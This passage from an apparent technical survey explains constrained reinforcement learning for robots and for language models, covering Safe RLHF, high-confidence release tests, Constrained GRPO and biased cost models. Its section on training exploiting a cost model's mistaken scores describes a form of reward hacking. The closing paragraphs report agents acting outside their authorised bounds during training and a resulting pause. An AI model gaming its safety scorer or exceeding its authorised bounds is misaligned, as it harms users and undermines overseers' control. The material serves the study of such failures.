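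Cooling seems to fit the proofs better. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) points out that rule-based controllers have kept data centres at suitable temperatures for years, and it uses such a controller as its trusted policy. But in the building experiments, the rule-based controller sometimes broke the engineers' written limits. It therefore had no safety margin, and an algorithm that requires a strictly safe baseline could not have started until someone relaxed those limits.

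### Short runs and missing failures

Short runs without violations are weak evidence of safety. The A1 trained for 74 minutes on its two walking tasks without a fall. If falls occurred at a constant rate, this result would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with one fall every 25 minutes, or about 19 in an eight-hour shift. Thirty safe trials of the quadrotor, treated as independent, rule out only failure rates above about 10%. The 564 trials of spinal stimulation give a much smaller upper bound of about 0.5%, but for a single patient.

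The experiments also rarely isolate the effect of the learning rule. Yang and colleagues did not train most of the competing methods on the robot because they could not complete ten runs without a fall. Luo and colleagues could not test parts of their system separately because each comparison would have needed a long period of similar weather and demand.

Papers often omit violations or report them vaguely, as they do with the falls of both walking robots. Yang and colleagues also report 115 minutes of hardware time in their abstract, but the times for the three tasks add up to 102. Selective publication probably makes training look safer still, since a group whose robot broke in the first week would have had little to report.

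## Cost constraints in language model training

No sensor can detect harm in a sentence the way a robot's bumper detects a collision. To train a language model under a cost limit, researchers therefore first train a second neural network, called a *cost model*, to score harm. They use its scores as the cost, so the limit can only be as accurate as those scores.

### A response as an episode

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes text generation as a CMDP. The state is the prompt and the text generated so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the language model. Transitions do not need to be estimated, because each token is added to the end of the text. In practice, the cost model scores only complete responses, so an episode is one response and its whole cost is assigned to the last token.

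Each episode starts with a prompt from a collection, so the expected cost is an average over prompts as well as responses. Suppose one prompt in ten asks for something harmful and the limit allows 5% harmful responses. The model can then comply with half of the harmful requests. Adding harmless prompts to the collection would let it comply with a larger share of them under the same limit.

### Safe RLHF

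In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on its scores. One comparison has to cover both helpfulness and harm, although a complete answer to a question about committing a crime is more helpful than a refusal and also more harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two and were the first to apply a CMDP to RLHF. They started from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and ran three rounds of the following steps:

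1. Collect prompts. From the second round on, these included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers from the current model, a practice called *red-teaming*.
2. Generate three to six different responses to each prompt.
3. Have crowdworkers label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. They then rank the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
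4. Train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.
5. Train the language model with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier.

The rankings alone do not determine which cost score separates harmful responses from harmless ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people judge response 1 more harmful than response 2 with probability σ(C₁ − C₂), where C is the cost score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Adding 10 to every score leaves this probability unchanged. Dai and colleagues therefore used the safety labels to set the boundary at zero, by also training the cost model so that σ(C) predicts the probability of a "harmful" label. A score of 2 then corresponds to an 88% probability of that label, and a score of −2 to 12%.

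Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to score at most zero. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this is hard to achieve with neural networks because it covers every possible response. They settled for limiting the average score to 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Since scores can be negative, safe responses offset harmful ones. If four responses in five score −5 and the fifth scores +5, the average is −3, which meets the stricter limit. Yet the cost model gives a response that scores +5 a 99% probability of being labeled "harmful", so by its estimate about a fifth of the responses are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead defines safety separately for each prompt and response, which rules out this offsetting.

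The multiplier λ rises and falls with the excess cost g, as in other Lagrangian methods, but each update multiplies λ by exp(ηλg) instead of adding ηg. This keeps λ positive but makes it slow to recover from low values. With η = 0.04, as in the last two rounds, and an average score 5 above the limit, an update raises λ by 22% when λ is 1 but by only 2% when it is 0.1. Rising from 0.1 to 1 takes about 46 updates. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that also process images.

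Crowdworkers judged 53% of Alpaca-7B's responses to a set of evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. Human ratings imply that the final model would win about 89% of direct comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4's evaluations, even the best of these, 1 and 2, gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier.

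This is good evidence that the whole procedure made one small model much safer on prompts like those in the evaluation. It is weaker evidence for the effect of the constraint itself, because the rounds also added new prompts and new labels. The cost model classified 96% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, probably because the remaining cases were harder. At that accuracy, it could not have verified the final harm rate of 2.45% without human labels.

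### What a high-confidence test certifies

Safe RLHF provides no bound on the probability that the finished model breaks the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test at the end. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the language model with a multiplier, adding an allowance for uncertainty to the average cost.
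3. Generate responses to the test prompts and score them with the cost model.
4. Release the model only if X̄ + t·s/√n ≤ α. Otherwise release nothing.

Here X̄ is the average score, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and n is the number of test responses. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence with a large sample. With 4,000 responses and a standard deviation of 5, a model passes if its average score is at least 0.10 below the limit.

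Under the theorem, the probability of releasing a model whose expected score exceeds α is at most δ. This bound assumes that the average score is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable with thousands of responses, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption can fail, for example when users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

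Even if both assumptions hold, the probability that a released model is safe can be lower than 1 − δ. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 models with δ = 0.1, and all of them have expected scores just above the limit. About ten will pass, even though they all exceed the limit. The theorem bounds how often an unsafe model passes the test, but the share of released models that are unsafe also depends on how good the candidates were.

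The test also bounds only the average score. If 3,600 of the 4,000 responses score −2 and the other 400 score +10, the average is −0.8 and the upper bound is about −0.73. The language model passes at a limit of zero, even though the cost model rates one response in ten as almost certainly harmful.

Testing the worst response would require a different kind of evidence, because no sample covers every response. Suppose people read all 4,000 sampled responses and find nothing harmful. They can conclude with 90% confidence that fewer than one response in about 1,700 is harmful, which still allows nearly 600 harmful responses in a million.

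Another weakness of the HC-RLHF certificate is that its cost limit of zero has no fixed meaning in terms of harm, and testing more prompts would not give it one. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels that fixed the zero point in Safe RLHF. Adding 10 to every score would not change how well the model fits the comparisons, but it could turn a pass into a failure.

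In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never released a model that broke the limit on a large held-out set. With 95% confidence, this rules out failure rates above 9.5%, just enough to support the promised 10%. But every candidate passed the test, so there was no example of the test rejecting an unsafe model. In a separate comparison with one run per limit, HC-RLHF met all five limits, which ranged from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

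Other successors change different parts of the method. RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty.

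### When the multiplier cancels out

Many researchers now train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It generates several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This avoids training a separate network to predict future reward, but it can remove the effect of a Lagrange multiplier.

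On a harmful prompt, the reward might be 1 − p and the penalty λp, where p is the estimated probability that a response gives harmful help. If two responses have p = 0.1 and p = 0.3, their penalised rewards are 0.9 and 0.7 when λ = 0, and 0 and −2 when λ = 9. GRPO rescales both pairs to +1 and −1, so raising the multiplier doesn't change the update, however large λ becomes.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) solves this by rescaling reward and cost separately before combining them with the multiplier. In the example, the two responses then get 1 + λ and −(1 + λ), so a higher multiplier has a stronger effect. The method also uses costs of 0 or 1, so the expected cost is the share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour. A limit on this share is easier to interpret than a limit on an average score.

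### A biased cost model moves the limit

Even when the multiplier works, the average score has to match the true rate of harm. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) tested what happens when the two differ. He trained a two-billion-parameter vision-language model under two limits: it could give harmful help on at most 10% of harmful prompts and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. A separate four-billion-parameter model, not specially trained for the task, supplied the probabilities.

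This scorer ranked responses fairly well but greatly overestimated refusals. On labelled training responses to harmless prompts, its average estimated refusal rate was 18%, while the true rate was 2%. If a scorer overestimates a rate by b, a multiplier that settles between zero and its cap holds the true rate at b below the limit α. Here that would be 10% − 16% = −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the model hardly ever refused a harmless request. The resulting pressure not to refuse made the limit on harm harder to meet.

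Han corrected the scores with a function fitted to labelled responses from training. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to roughly 0.01. The function never reverses the order of two responses, but it gives some different responses the same score, so he used the corrected scores in the penalty and the multiplier update and kept the original scores in the main reward. The table shows the average share of harmful responses over three training runs. The last two rows use the separate rescaling from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

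| Training | Held-out attacks | HADES, an unfamiliar set of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 28.9% |
| Limits with original scores | 7.6% | 23.6% |
| Limits with corrected scores | 4.8% | 12.8% |

When Han used the corrected scores with ordinary GRPO rescaling, the multiplier rose but harm did not fall, as the calculation above predicts. In another test, with a different scorer, he replaced each probability p in the penalty and the multiplier update with p³, which lowers the scores (0.5 becomes 0.125) but keeps the responses in the same order. The multiplier fell to zero and 12.2% of responses were harmful, compared with 7.5% for the unmodified scores. This is strong evidence that a cost model can rank responses well and still be useless for enforcing a limit.

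The harm rates are less certain. A language model judged the responses, and the same model had supplied the labels for the correction, although labels from a different model gave similar results. One person checked 200 responses and found that the judge had missed about a quarter of the harmful ones. The results for HADES also show that whether a limit holds depends on the prompts, since the best version stayed below 10% on the first set of attacks but exceeded it on the second.

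### How training finds the errors

A constant bias is relatively easy to correct. Errors that affect only some responses are worse, because training makes those responses more common. The robot that picked among 100 routes by estimated cost had a similar problem, but its errors were random and would have averaged out with more measurements, whereas a trained cost model repeats the same error every time it scores the same response.

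RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. (Here β is a weight, not the cost of a baseline.) For a fixed multiplier, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp( (r(y) − λC(y)) / β ),

where π₀ is the original model and r the reward score. A small β allows more optimisation pressure.

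Suppose the original model refuses half of all harmful requests and complies with the rest. A refusal has reward 0 and cost score −2, while a harmful answer has reward 3. The cost model gives nearly all harmful answers a score of +3, but it mistakenly gives −2 to one unusual kind, which makes up only 0.05% of the original responses. Let λ be high enough that the harmful answers with a score of +3 practically disappear. The unusual kind then becomes more common as β falls:

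| Weight β | Responses of the mistaken kind | Average cost score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | −2 |
| 0.5 | 29% | −2 |
| 0.25 | 99% | −2 |

Raising the multiplier further does not help, since a refusal and a mistaken answer have the same cost score. Nor does the high-confidence test, which uses the same cost model and computes an average of −2 in all three cases. Human readers would notice the problem quickly, because at β = 0.5, ten randomly chosen responses to harmful requests would include at least one harmful answer 97% of the time.

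The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, but real runs usually stop earlier. In one of Han's 80-step runs, the corrected estimates stayed within 0.03 of the labelled rates from step 20 onwards, so such errors had little effect there. This is somewhat reassuring for short runs, but it does not show what would happen with longer training or a more capable model.

The main way to limit a cost model's errors during training is to collect fresh labels. Safe RLHF collected labels on the current model's responses in every round, so crowdworkers could catch a new kind of harmful answer before the next round. The cost model stayed fixed within each round, so its errors could still grow. Han also took labels from several stages of a training run, because the scorer's bias on harm changed as the model learned.

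### Limits while the agent is still training

All these methods are meant to produce a safe final model. In Safe RLHF, the language model may generate thousands of harmful responses during training, but these go only to the scoring models and, between rounds, to crowdworkers. HC-RLHF tests the model after training, so earlier violations do not affect its guarantee. Allowing violations during training is reasonable when no user sees the text.

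A cost model and a multiplier are not enough to constrain an agent that can run programs, change files or contact other computers while it trains. The cost model typically scores an episode after it ends, when any harmful action has already had its effect. The multiplier then makes similar actions less likely, but it cannot undo the first one. A limit on average cost would also permit some such actions, and more of them the longer training lasts.

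Restricting what the agent can do at each step addresses this more directly. For language model agents that make clinical decisions, *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) combines Constrained GRPO with action masking. As with puzzles, the masking depends on a correct list of permitted actions. No such list exists for an agent that can write arbitrary code, so engineers have to restrict the environment it runs in instead.

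In 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after agents had acted outside their authorised bounds. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it cannot yet count on a model's alignment to prevent harm.
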